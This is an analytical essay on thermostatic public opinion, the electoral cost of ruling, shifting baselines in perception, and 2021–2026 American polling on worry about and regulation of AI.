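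The Biden years are more useful for telling the two apart. Congress made the insurance subsidies more generous in 2021, and repeal was unlikely while Biden was president. A thermostatic public should have wanted less government health care, but support for the law kept growing. Tesler notes that by the end of 2024, net support had reached then-record highs in polls by Gallup, Civiqs and KFF, a health research organization.

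| Period | Change in policy | Thermostatic prediction | Self-reinforcing prediction | What opinion did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | New law, main benefits from 2014 | Demand for more falls | Support rises once benefits arrive | Support for government health care fell |
| 2017 | Attempted repeal | Demand rises | Support rises | Supporters of the law came to outnumber opponents |
| 2021–2024 | Larger subsidies | Demand for more falls | Support rises | Support for the law reached a record |

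The first period fits the thermostatic model better and the last fits self-reinforcement, as one would expect if a program needs time to build a constituency. But the surveys asked about approval of the law, which is closer to $P^*$ than to $R$, so approval could rise even while people wanted less further expansion. The pandemic and the Republicans' decision to attack Biden mainly on other issues could also have raised support, even if no one valued the law more because they had benefited from it.

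Comparing people within the country avoids some of these problems, because everyone had the same president and national news. Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton (2021) found higher approval of the law in states that had expanded Medicaid than in states that had not. The difference was largest among less educated adults under 65, the people the expansion was meant to help. The difference appeared only after the 2016 election made repeal a real threat, which suggests that receiving the benefit mattered mostly once people thought they might lose it.

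Other comparisons between people have produced similar results. Republicans and Democrats differed less about the Affordable Care Act if they had bought insurance through its marketplaces than if they had coverage from an employer. Amy Lerman and Katherine McCabe (2017) compared people just over 65, who qualify for Medicare, with people just under 65. The older group was more supportive of both Medicare and the Affordable Care Act, especially among Republicans. Because the two groups are otherwise very similar, this is good evidence that experience of public insurance can change people's opinions, even against their party's position.

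In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* (2018), Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler found that people who had used the Affordable Care Act's subsidies or gained insurance through it were more likely to say it had improved access to health care. They also caution that feedback does not always occur and that other forces can offset it. The popular provision that lets people under 26 stay on their parents' insurance did not make young people more likely to vote. They may have credited their parents and the insurance company, since no government agency sent them anything.

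Medicaid expansion raised voter turnout slightly, but the increase soon faded. Turnout rose among both Democrats who approved of the law and Republicans who opposed it.

In October 2025 Democrats in Congress refused to fund the government unless Republicans extended the larger subsidies, due to expire that December, and reversed planned cuts to Medicaid. Large majorities in the polls mentioned earlier sided with the Democrats. Both mechanisms predict this opposition to cuts, so these polls can't show which one caused it. The resulting shutdown ended in November without an extension, and the larger subsidies expired on schedule.

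The law's beneficiaries had less political protection than Social Security's. Retired people keep their pensions for life and have AARP to lobby for them, whereas people move in and out of the insurance marketplaces as they change jobs. The larger subsidies had also existed for less than five years. The Medicaid cuts were due to take effect over three years, so many of the people who would lose coverage still had it when Congress was deciding.

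## Why do governing parties lose votes?

Governments usually win a smaller share of the vote than they did at the previous election. Political scientists use the term "cost of ruling" for the votes that governing parties tend to lose simply because they have been in office. *The Cost of Ruling* (Nannestad and Paldam, 1999) measured this loss in 282 elections in 19 established democracies between 1948 and 1997. A government that ruled for a normal period lost about 2¼ percentage points.

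It is odd that governing parties tend to lose votes, because the average government should by definition perform about as well as voters expect. If voters judged governments only against reasonable expectations, vote gains and losses would cancel out.

Individual results vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 4½ points in parliamentary systems, so roughly three governments in ten should gain votes. But the average over all 282 elections, a loss of 2.54 points, is about seven times its standard error. Country averages ranged from a gain of 0.67 points in Germany to a loss of 5.39 in Luxembourg, but with only 8 to 21 elections per country, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Nannestad and Paldam found no sign that the size of the loss depends on the electoral system or the number of parties.

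The cost does seem to grow with time in office.

| Time in office before the election | Elections | Average change in the government's vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 37 | −0.95 |
| 1 to 2 years | 37 | −0.88 |
| 2 to 3 years | 68 | −2.50 |
| 3 to 4 years | 97 | −2.49 |
| More than 4 years | 43 | −6.12 |

In normal elections this comes to about 0.66 points a year. The true rate may be lower, because governments that can choose the election date tend to call early elections when they are popular. The figures also cover only one period between elections, so they don't show whether a party keeps losing votes through a second and third term. In Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States, ruling parties have tended to hold a fairly steady share until the election that removes them. This is partly true by definition, since a party's time in office ends only when it does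 badly.

Governing parties' vote losses rose from about 2 points to about 5 in the 1990s. Nannestad and Paldam suspected economic causes but did not test them.

### Policy that moves too far

The thermostatic explanation is that governing parties lose votes because they keep moving policy in their own direction until it is too far from what the average voter wants. Wlezien (2016), in *Policy (Mis) Representation and the Cost of Ruling*, tested this on American presidential elections by comparing the number of laws produced in each term with the number predicted from policy mood. The coefficient was −0.29 (standard error 0.07), so a difference of four laws from the prediction meant the president's party lost about 1% of the vote. Other researchers reran the analysis with his data and code and got the same figure, which makes a calculation error unlikely. But the mood series starts in 1952,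 so the estimate uses at most 16 elections.

Policy drift can lead people with consistent views to vote against every government, as Martin Paldam and Peter Skott showed in *A rational voter explanation of the cost of ruling* (1995). Suppose the median voter is at 50 on a left-right scale, and the parties stand at 45 and 55. Policy takes time to change conditions, so people near 50 get the best average result if the parties take turns. In the model, the middle third of the voters between the two parties switch at every election. If 7% of voters are between the parties, the government loses 2.3 points each time, almost exactly the observed loss. However, the 7% is a guess, and Nannestad and Paldam see no reason why it should be the same in countries as different as Sweden and Japan.

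Matt Grossmann and Wlezien applied the thermostatic model to Congress in *A Thermostatic Model of Congressional Elections* (2024). Grossmann had argued in 2018 that winning on policy usually leads to losing elections. But he also noted, in a passage reprinted in HotAir's *Voters like a political party until it passes laws* (2018), that voters turned against Bill Clinton's party in 1994 after his health care plan and against George W. Bush's in 2006 after his Social Security plan, even though Congress passed neither plan. Voters may have been reacting to what the president wanted to do, or to something else.

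### Balancing the president

The president's party almost always loses ground in American midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's term. Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* counts only two exceptions since the 1930s.

One explanation is balancing, which means voting for the opposition in Congress to moderate the president's policies. Suppose a voter wants policy at 60, the president's party wants 80 and the opposition wants 40. If the two parties share power and meet halfway, she gets 60. She can therefore vote against the president's party at the midterm without regretting her vote for the president.

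Joseph Bafumi, Robert Erikson and Wlezien supported this explanation in 2010 with polls on how people planned to vote for Congress. Early in a midterm year, the polls suggested a normal result. As the election approached, support moved toward the party out of power, even though presidents were not generally becoming less popular.

*Voice and Balancing in US Congressional Elections* (2021) adds a second motive, voice. Voters may use the midterm to warn the president that they will defect at the next presidential election unless policy changes. Unlike balancing, which works through Congress, voice works only if the president takes the warning seriously.

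The economist Brian Knight used survey data from presidential and midterm years to estimate several causes of midterm losses together, including changes in who turns out to vote. The largest was a "presidential penalty", a tendency to vote against the president's party at midterms. Balancing, voice and policy drift could all produce such a penalty, so the result does little to distinguish between them.

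### Losses, broken promises and bad news

Nannestad and Paldam prefer the explanation that people punish a government more for a deterioration than they reward it for an equal improvement. In the studies they draw on, an improvement typically counts a third as much as an equal deterioration. Under this explanation, a government can lose votes even if policy has not moved away from voters.

In one of their examples, two economic indicators improve by a point each and two worsen by a point each. Each improvement gains the government a third of a point, and each deterioration costs it a full point:

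$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 2 \times 1 \approx -1.3$$

The government loses votes even though the gains and losses were equal. Nannestad and Paldam give 2.6 for this example, apparently because they added the two effects instead of subtracting one from the other. With the correct arithmetic, the indicators would each have to move by about 1.7 points to produce the observed cost of ruling, which is still plausible. The explanation also predicts larger vote losses in less stable economies, and Nannestad and Paldam cite research that found much larger ones in Latin America.

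An older idea is that a party wins by making incompatible promises, such as lower taxes for one group and better services for another. Once in office it has to choose between them, and its supporters leave group by group. Nannestad and Paldam object that losses would be so similar across countries only if every country had the same share of gullible voters, which they call a "constant sucker-fraction".

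The last explanation is news coverage. Thesen, Mortensen and Green-Pedersen (2019), in *Cost of ruling as a game of tones*, link governments' losses to bad news that accumulates while they are in office. In a follow-up, Thesen, Green-Pedersen and Mortensen (2024) point out that governments get more media attention than the opposition, and that this attention is more negative. They find that this attention lowers support for the government. A government could then lose votes without changing any policy. But some bad news is about unpopular policies or a weak economy, so coverage may partly be how other causes reach voters.

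### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that governments lose votes, so another defeat doesn't help much in choosing among them. They differ in when they predict large losses.

| Explanation | Losses should be larger when | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drift | The government moves policy further than people want | Equal losses for governments that changed very little |
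| Balancing | The president's party also controls Congress | Equal losses when the opposition already controls Congress |
| Losses weigh more than gains | Economic conditions are unstable | Equal losses in calm and unstable periods |
| Disappointed supporters | The party made incompatible promises | Defectors who mostly got what they were promised |
| Bad news | Coverage of the government is more negative | Equal losses after favorable coverage |

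The political scientist Carlos Algara compared some of these causes using about 80 years of polls on voting for Congress. He described the results to Grossmann in the podcast interview *What predicts midterm election results?* (2026). Changes in policy mood and the president's approval rating predicted which party people preferred. Neither economic conditions nor the amount of conflict between the parties improved the prediction once he accounted for mood and approval.

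This favors the thermostatic explanation, but not decisively. Algara thinks the economy probably affects votes through the president's approval. Since mood tends to move against the governing party anyway, a link between mood and votes does not show that people were reacting to policy. Wlezien's comparison of laws with mood tests for such a reaction more directly, but with far less data.

The evidence on balancing is also mixed. Since 1990, party control of the House has changed only at midterms when the president's party held both chambers. Balancing would explain this, but so would policy drift, because a party that controls the presidency and both chambers can pass more laws. Jacobson's *Presidential Downballot Losses* reports that since the Second World War presidents' parties have also lost governorships and seats in state legislatures. State politicians don't vote on federal laws, so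 electing them is a poor way to balance a president. Those losses look more like punishment or a reaction to the party label.

### The defeats of 2024

Governing parties lost votes in most of the large democracies that voted in 2024. The British Conservatives fell from 44% to 24% of the vote, and the African National Congress in South Africa fell from 58% to 40%. Japan's ruling coalition lost its majority. In the United States, the Democrats lost the presidency and the Senate. In Mexico, by contrast, the governing party kept the presidency with a larger share of the vote.

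Policy drift can explain why governments of both left and right lost, since each might have gone too far in its own direction, but not why so many lost heavily in the same year. The rise in prices after the pandemic is a better candidate because it affected nearly all of these countries. In the United States, inflation had slowed by 2024 and the economy was growing, but the Democrats got little credit, as one would expect if voters give more weight to losses than to gains.

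The American result is particularly hard to explain with a simple thermostatic account, because policy mood was still unusually liberal in 2024. The Democrats may have lost votes because of the shift to the right on immigration.

### The midterms of 2026

Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress going into the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and they lost both chambers. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54 of 100. The Associated Press estimated that Democrats would finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats.

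In March, Algara expected the Democrats to win the House but thought the Senate could go either way. He doubted that the cost of living would decide the election and thought Republican legislation mattered more, including a large tax law and a much bigger budget for immigration enforcement. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) instead attributed the result to anger over living costs, tariffs and the war with Iran. The two explanations are hard to separate because tariffs are a policy change that also raises prices.

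### What an election can and cannot correct

Voting a party out does not repeal its policies. Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, and he promised to veto Democratic bills, according to Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats are well short of both. They can block new laws and appointments and bargain over the yearly budget, but the 2025 tax law stays in force unless Trump agrees to change it. So the election can stop policy from moving further from what people want without moving it back toward them.

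Replacing the head of government usually brings more policy change and better national performance than keeping the incumbent. *Electoral Turnovers*, by Marx, Pons and Rollet, found this by comparing narrow defeats of incumbents with narrow victories in presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945.

The prospect of defeat may also restrain governments less than one would hope. Algara thinks congressional majorities push through unpopular laws because they expect to have only two years to act. Nannestad and Paldam reached a similar conclusion from the cost of ruling. Manipulating the economy before an election can win a government few votes compared with those it will probably lose anyway, so it may as well pursue its own goals.

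Changing the governing party can also push policy past what the public wants. Suppose the public wants policy at 60, one party wants 80 and the other wants 40. Whichever party governs closes a quarter of the remaining distance to its own goal each year, and voters replace it every four years. If policy starts at 50 under the first party, it reaches about 70.5 by the next election. The second party brings it down to about 50, and the first then takes it back to about 70. Policy averages close to what the public wants but never settles there. With a change of government every two years, the swings would be about half as large. This pattern resembles McGann and colleagues' account of Britain, where each new government pushed spending strongly in its own direction.

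In that example, voters can choose which way policy moves. If both parties wanted 80, changing the government would not bring policy back to 60. In Paldam and Skott's model, voters have no policy reason to switch between identical parties, so the cost of ruling disappears. Real voters might still remove a government over high prices or a scandal, but its successor would continue the same policy. To change that policy, voters would need a new party, a referendum or a revolt within one of the existing parties.

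## Would people notice a change made in small steps?

Voters try to reverse a policy change only if they notice it. Journalists have an obvious story when a government doubles a program's spending in one budget, but at 3% growth a year the doubling takes 24 years and no single year stands out. If people compare each year only with the last few, they may never object to the total increase.

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks it first knew as normal and measured later losses from there. A reference point that moves with recent experience is called a shifting baseline. If stocks fall by 20% in every generation, 59% of the fish are gone after four generations, though each generation has seen a loss of only 20%.

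The same thing happens among people who fish for a living. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, though older fishers could remember it.

Pauly's baseline shifts as younger people replace older ones, but a person's own reference point can move too. The psychologist Harry Helson argued that people judge what they see or feel against a level set by past experience, which he called the adaptation level. A room at 18 degrees feels warm to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone leaving a sauna. How quickly this level moves over years matters for the thermostatic model, and the best measurement of that speed comes from research on weather.

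### How long strange weather stays strange

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter to measure how unusual people find a temperature. They collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those containing weather words. For each county and week of the year, they compared recent temperatures with the average for 1981 to 1990. Some places had warmed a lot since then and others hardly at all, so the researchers could test whether people who had already lived through several years of unusual temperatures still commented on another.

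People mostly did not notice when the weather changed gradually. An unusually cold week in a cold season led people to post more about the weather, but this increase disappeared in counties that had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise and depends on limiting the analysis to humid places.

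People had stopped remarking on the weather, but it still bothered them. To check whether they had adapted to the cold, for example by buying better coats, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood worsened in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure.

A rough calculation shows how such a baseline would hide a steady trend. If people gave equal weight to the years from two to eight back, their reference point would be five years old on average. With warming of 0.04 degrees a year, they would always feel that it was 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after 50 years, when the real change would be 2 degrees. Moore and colleagues did a more careful version with climate simulations for this century under high emissions. About a quarter of years were cooler than people would expect from the shifting baseline.

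Posts about the weather are only indirect evidence of demand for a policy. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change was related to how far local temperatures departed from the recent baseline, even after accounting for warming since the 1980s, but they call this an initial result. They also expect people to get used to storms, floods and fires less easily than to average temperatures.

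### The same trend with and without a threshold

If gradual change is hard to see, how people encounter it may matter as much as its size. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans a graph of winters in an invented town from 1939 to 2019. Half saw the average temperature each winter, while the other half saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. The researchers built the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both.

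People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The difference in ratings between the groups was about the same for five real lakes.

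In a second experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake graph reported a point where the pattern suddenly changed, against 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither kind of graph contained one. Liu and colleagues explain this with a statistical model that detects sudden breaks. A slow rise in temperature is hard to see amid the ordinary variation between winters, but a lake that usually froze and now usually doesn't seems to have changed suddenly. People who thought they saw a break also rated the impact of climate change higher. Part of the effect may be emotional, since losing skating on a lake is sadder than a change in a number, but relabeling the same graph as above or below 29°F made little difference when the trend was clear.

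Policies differ in the same way. Everyone nearby can see when a hospital closes, but if a hospital's average wait grows by two days a year, nobody can point to the date when it became too long. The comparison is loose, because participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, while people who live through a trend see it one year at a time and forget much of it.

### When people go on finding what has become rare

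The shifting baseline can also keep people complaining about something that is getting better. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Telling them that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent this, nor did paying them to be consistent.

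Judgments about people and ethics shifted too. When threatening faces became rare, participants started to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have approved before.

One explanation is that people judge a case partly by its rank among the cases they have seen lately. On a scale from 0 (purple) to 100 (blue), a dot at 50 is bluer than half of the dots if all shades are equally common, but bluer than 94% of them if only 6% are above 50. If a person's impression is the average of the dot's rank and its position in the full range, which is still 0.5, the impression rises from 0.5 to 0.72 and the dot looks blue. According to Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, the effect shrinks or disappears when experimenters also stretch the range of blue shades, as this explanation predicts.

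Suppose a government tightens its rules on river pollution. The worst rivers recover, people start to call moderately dirty rivers polluted, and demand for even tighter rules stays the same. In the thermostatic model, the public's preferred level of regulation has risen along with policy.

When Levari and colleagues reversed the experiment and made blue dots more common, students became less willing to call a dot blue. This is closer to the weather result, since a standard that follows recent experience hides deterioration as well as progress. But the effect also appeared when the researchers made blue dots rare all at once, so it did not depend on small steps. This suggests that people adjust to whatever they are now seeing. A sudden change in policy may therefore provoke a reaction at first and still become normal later.

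The effect is not universal. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with many studies of visual search, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies that found the widening in judgments of women's bodies but not of men's. These results all come from within a laboratory session, so they provide little evidence about how a concept such as "too much government" shifts over a decade.

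### Slow attacks on democracy

The best political evidence concerns leaders who weaken democracy step by step. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) described to 4,234 Americans an imaginary governor who shared their party and policy views. The governor committed a series of undemocratic acts, and after each stage respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election.

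Respondents took longer to turn against the governor when the acts escalated from mild to severe than when the same acts came in the opposite order. Acts in no particular order delayed opposition about as long. Most respondents still eventually voted to remove a governor they otherwise agreed with. Some who waited may have noticed the first act but wanted more evidence of what the governor intended.

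Respondents in Yeung's experiment punished a leader sooner when the leader did something outrageous first. In theory, starting that way could have lowered their expectations and made the leader's later actions look moderate by comparison.

Outside an experiment, voters don't get a list of what their governor has done. Hern (2025), in *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes*, studied 98 competitive African elections between 1991 and 2023. Voters removed leaders who were concentrating power only when the leaders did so visibly, for instance by arresting opponents or closing critical media. Obscure changes to voting rules and gradual packing of courts are much harder to recognize. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, similarly found in American survey experiments that people saw actions that prepare for a power grab as much less threatening than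 the power grab itself.

These results do not isolate the effect of speed. Arresting an opponent is faster than redrawing districts, but it is also more shocking and easier to understand. Leaders may also turn to open repression because they are already losing. Hern examined this possibility in nine recent elections.

Governments can also change policy by not updating it. A benefit fixed at $1,000 a month buys about a quarter less after ten years of 3% annual inflation, even though no legislator voted for a cut. News coverage can miss such a cut, as it did with the defense budget.

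None of these studies tests the thermostatic response itself. A direct test would compare places that made the same policy change in one step with places that made it over ten years, surveying the same people every year on whether they wanted more or less of the policy. The closest evidence is Wlezien's finding that the defense budget had to keep growing just to hold net support steady, as if people had come to treat growth as normal. But they could also have wanted more defense as the country got richer, or for some other reason that his equation did not include.

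### What adaptation does to the loop

A simple extension of the loop shows why this could matter. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose something other than public demand, such as lobbying or the habits of officials, pushes policy up by $d$ points a year. Policymakers still correct a share $g$ of the gap between policy and what people want. In addition, the preferred level moves toward current policy by a share $a$ of that gap. If $G = P - P^*$ is how far policy exceeds what people want, then

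$$P_{t+1} = P_t + d - gG_t, \qquad P^*_{t+1} = P^*_t + aG_t$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$G_{t+1} = (1 - a - g)\,G_t + d$$

The gap stops changing when the yearly push equals what adaptation and correction together remove, which happens at

$$G = \frac{d}{a+g}$$

Policy does not stop there. Each year it still rises by the push minus the correction:

$$d - g\,\frac{d}{a+g} = \frac{d\,a}{a+g}$$

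In both of the following cases, policy starts exactly where people want it, at 60, with a push of 2 points a year and a correction rate of 0.25. In the first case, people never adapt. In the second, $a$ is also 0.25, which amounts to people judging policy by where it stood about four years earlier.

| Year | No adaptation: $P$ | No adaptation: gap | Adaptation: $P$ | Adaptation: $P^*$ | Adaptation: gap |
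|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 62 | 2 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 66.1 | 6.1 | 66.9 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 72 | 68 | 4 |
| 20 | 68 | 8 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 30 | 68 | 8 | 92 | 88 | 4 |

Without adaptation, policy stops 8 points above what people want, because at that point their complaints offset the push. With adaptation, people are half as dissatisfied, and policy rises by a point a year for as long as the push lasts. Slower adaptation slows the rise but doesn't end it. If $a$ is 0.05, policy still rises by a third of a point a year. More responsive politicians also slow the rise without ending it.

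In this version of the model, small steps lead to the same result as a single jump. If a slow push adds 20 points over ten years and then stops, policy and the preferred level meet at 70. They also meet at 70 if policy jumps by 20 points at once. People object more strongly to the jump, because the gap between policy and the preferred level peaks at 20 points, compared with at most 4 under the slow push.

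That difference becomes decisive if politicians ignore mild complaints. Suppose they act only when the gap is above 5 points, and people adapt by half of the gap each year. With a push of 2 points a year, the gap never exceeds 4, so politicians never correct it and policy rises by the full 2 points each year. They would respond immediately to a sudden jump of 20 points.

### What "more or less than now" leaves out

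The usual survey questions are poor at detecting this kind of drift, because they ask people to compare what they want with policy "now", which changes. In the example with adaptation, the pollster finds the same mild preference for less in year 10, year 20 and year 30. The pollster might correctly report that policy stayed close to public opinion throughout, but miss that this was only because opinion followed policy up by 20 points between year 10 and year 30. Gallup's question on whether to keep immigration at its "present level" has the same weakness, since that level was different in 2016 and 2024.

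A question with a fixed reference point would show the movement. Pollsters could ask whether spending, adjusted for inflation, should be higher or lower than it was in 2010, or how many immigrants the country should admit each year. Climate scientists similarly compare every year with the same thirty-year average.

Few people remember what the government spent in 2010, so the interviewer has to tell them. Because this makes respondents better informed than the public they are supposed to represent, the interviewer should ask the usual question first. The wording also has to be concrete. The experiments with dots and research proposals suggest that what people count as "strict" may shift, even if a survey uses the same word every year. It is safer to describe the same few cases each time, such as a specific fine for a particular offense, and ask whether each is too harsh.

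### Getting used to something or coming to agree with it

Someone who opposed a smoking ban in restaurants may come to prefer it after five years. She remembers what restaurants were like before and has learned something about her own tastes. Her preferred level has changed for a good reason, much as people can start to support a program after experiencing it. A survey that counted her old opinion as her current one would misrepresent her.

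A commuter whose train has become a minute slower every year may also have stopped complaining. If he sees the timetable from twenty years ago and is furious, he had lost track of how much slower the train had become, rather than changed his mind about trains. The table would look the same for him as for her if $P^*$ stood for the standard he uses when he answers a poll. But he would still really want 60, and by year 20 policy would be 22 points away from that while he reported a gap of 4.

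An experiment like the ones on education spending could distinguish these two kinds of people if it told half of the respondents how the policy had changed over twenty years, as well as its current level. If the informed half objected much more, many people had failed to notice the change, whereas similar answers from both halves would mean that people had probably accepted it. Moore and colleagues' measure of mood offers a second check that doesn't rely on opinions, because the change should no longer worsen the mood of people who have really adapted.

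Young people never knew the earlier policy, so they have neither changed their minds nor overlooked a change they lived through. Like the young fishers, they can judge the change only if someone tells them about it.

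## Are attitudes toward AI moving as the model predicts?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread fast enough for most people to notice, unlike a hospital wait that lengthens by two days a year. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 67% of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times in the previous month, and 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about it, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. If the thermostatic model applies, people should want less additional AI as it spreads, and more rules when the government loosens them.

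### Rules on AI and the amount of AI

Testing this prediction requires deciding what $P$ stands for. It could be government rules on AI or the amount of AI in use, which depends mostly on companies and their customers. A person who thinks AI has spread too far will usually want less AI and more rules, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose people want one unit of rules for every two units of AI. At 40 units of AI they want 20 units of rules, and the government has 15 in place, so they ask for 5 more. AI then grows to 60 units, so people want 30 units of rules. If the government has added 5 units in the meantime, it has 20 in place, and people ask for 10 more, twice as many as before. A researcher who ignored the growth of AI would wrongly conclude that regulating AI makes people want more regulation.

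Survey questions about AI also differ in which preference they measure. Asking whether the government regulates AI too little measures $R$ for rules. Asking whether AI is developing too fast measures $R$ for its speed rather than its amount. If AI use grows by 10 points a year and people would prefer 6, they can answer "too fast" every year while use climbs from 20% to 60% in four years. Questions about general worry measure $R$ less well than either, because a worried person may still think the present amount of AI is about right.

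### Worry about AI since 2021

Unfortunately, the longest American series measures worry. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentages who were more concerned than excited.

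| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use. Concern hardly moved after that, although use kept growing. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 48% of registered voters said they used AI at least monthly, up 6 points from June. The timing of the early increase fits a reaction to the spread of AI, but if people had reacted to each increase in use, concern should have kept rising.

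The national figure is flat partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. From 2021 to 2023, concern rose by between 11 and 18 points in all four groups, a pattern much like the parallel publics found in research on spending. From 2023 to 2026, it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain changes that large.

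Young people also use AI the most. In the December poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use it monthly, so their growing concern could be a reaction to how much of it they see. They are less likely to be reacting to harm they have already suffered. In January 2026, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them, and 28% said it had harmed them (Fox News, 2026).

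People may be more worried about AI's future effects. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The table compares that increase with the change in concern over the same two years.

| Age group | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 (points) | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 (points) |
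|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The two columns rank the groups in the same order. With only four groups, this would happen by chance one time in 24, so the match is only suggestive. A September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults also supports it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, while pessimism did not closely follow age or party.

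Fear for jobs probably lowers the amount of AI people want. In a poll, this looks the same as a reaction to AI's spread. The difference would appear only if AI stopped spreading or retreated, because people who had only been reacting to the spread would then be satisfied sooner than people who had come to want less AI.

Other pollsters have found that worry is still rising. In Fox's December poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, while Pew's figure for all adults fell by 2 points from 2023 to 2025. Both can be right because Fox measures how strongly people worry, so its figure can rise when people who were already more concerned than excited become more alarmed.

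### Too fast and too little regulated

In polls that ask about relative preferences, most Americans say AI is moving too fast. In Fox's January poll, about 60% of voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, 30% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. A poll later in the year by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, used slightly different wording and found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

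The Annenberg survey had the question closest to the usual ones on government spending. In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Net support for more regulation was therefore +57. Even among the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% wanted more regulation.

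These answers show a large gap between what people want and what they have, but not whether the gap grew as AI spread. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the same relative question repeatedly, preferably also in countries that have changed their rules in different directions.

The two questions about speed were asked months apart. By the time of the second, company leaders had begun calling for a slowdown, and the risk that AI might escape human control was becoming a more pressing public concern. If alarming news strongly affected opinion, one would expect the second figure to be much higher than the first. It is 4 points higher, a difference that the change of wording and sampling error could easily explain. This is weak evidence against a large effect, and it can't rule out a smaller one.

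People who want AI to slow down may still want more of it eventually. In the CBS survey, very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, most thought the country had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. More concern about AI also doesn't always mean more demand for rules. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77% of voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The share was lower among voters under 30 (69%) than among those 65 and over (84%), although young people's concern had been rising fastest.

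### Democrats and Republicans

In Pew's early surveys, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats. In recent polls by other organizations, Democrats are the more worried party.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, 2026) | About three-quarters | About half |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, early 2026) | 77% | 53% |
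| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI, employed people only (Annenberg, early 2026) | 50% | 32% |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation (Fox, May 2026) | 83% | 77% |

The questions differ from Pew's, so the table cannot prove that the parties have changed places. Fox's repeated question on worry is better evidence that they have moved apart. Between late 2023 and late 2025, worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents but by only 7 points overall, so it must have risen less among Republicans. Donald Trump took office during that period and opposed slowing AI development. Some Democrats may have been responding to party cues, and some Republicans may have come to trust AI more because their president supports it.

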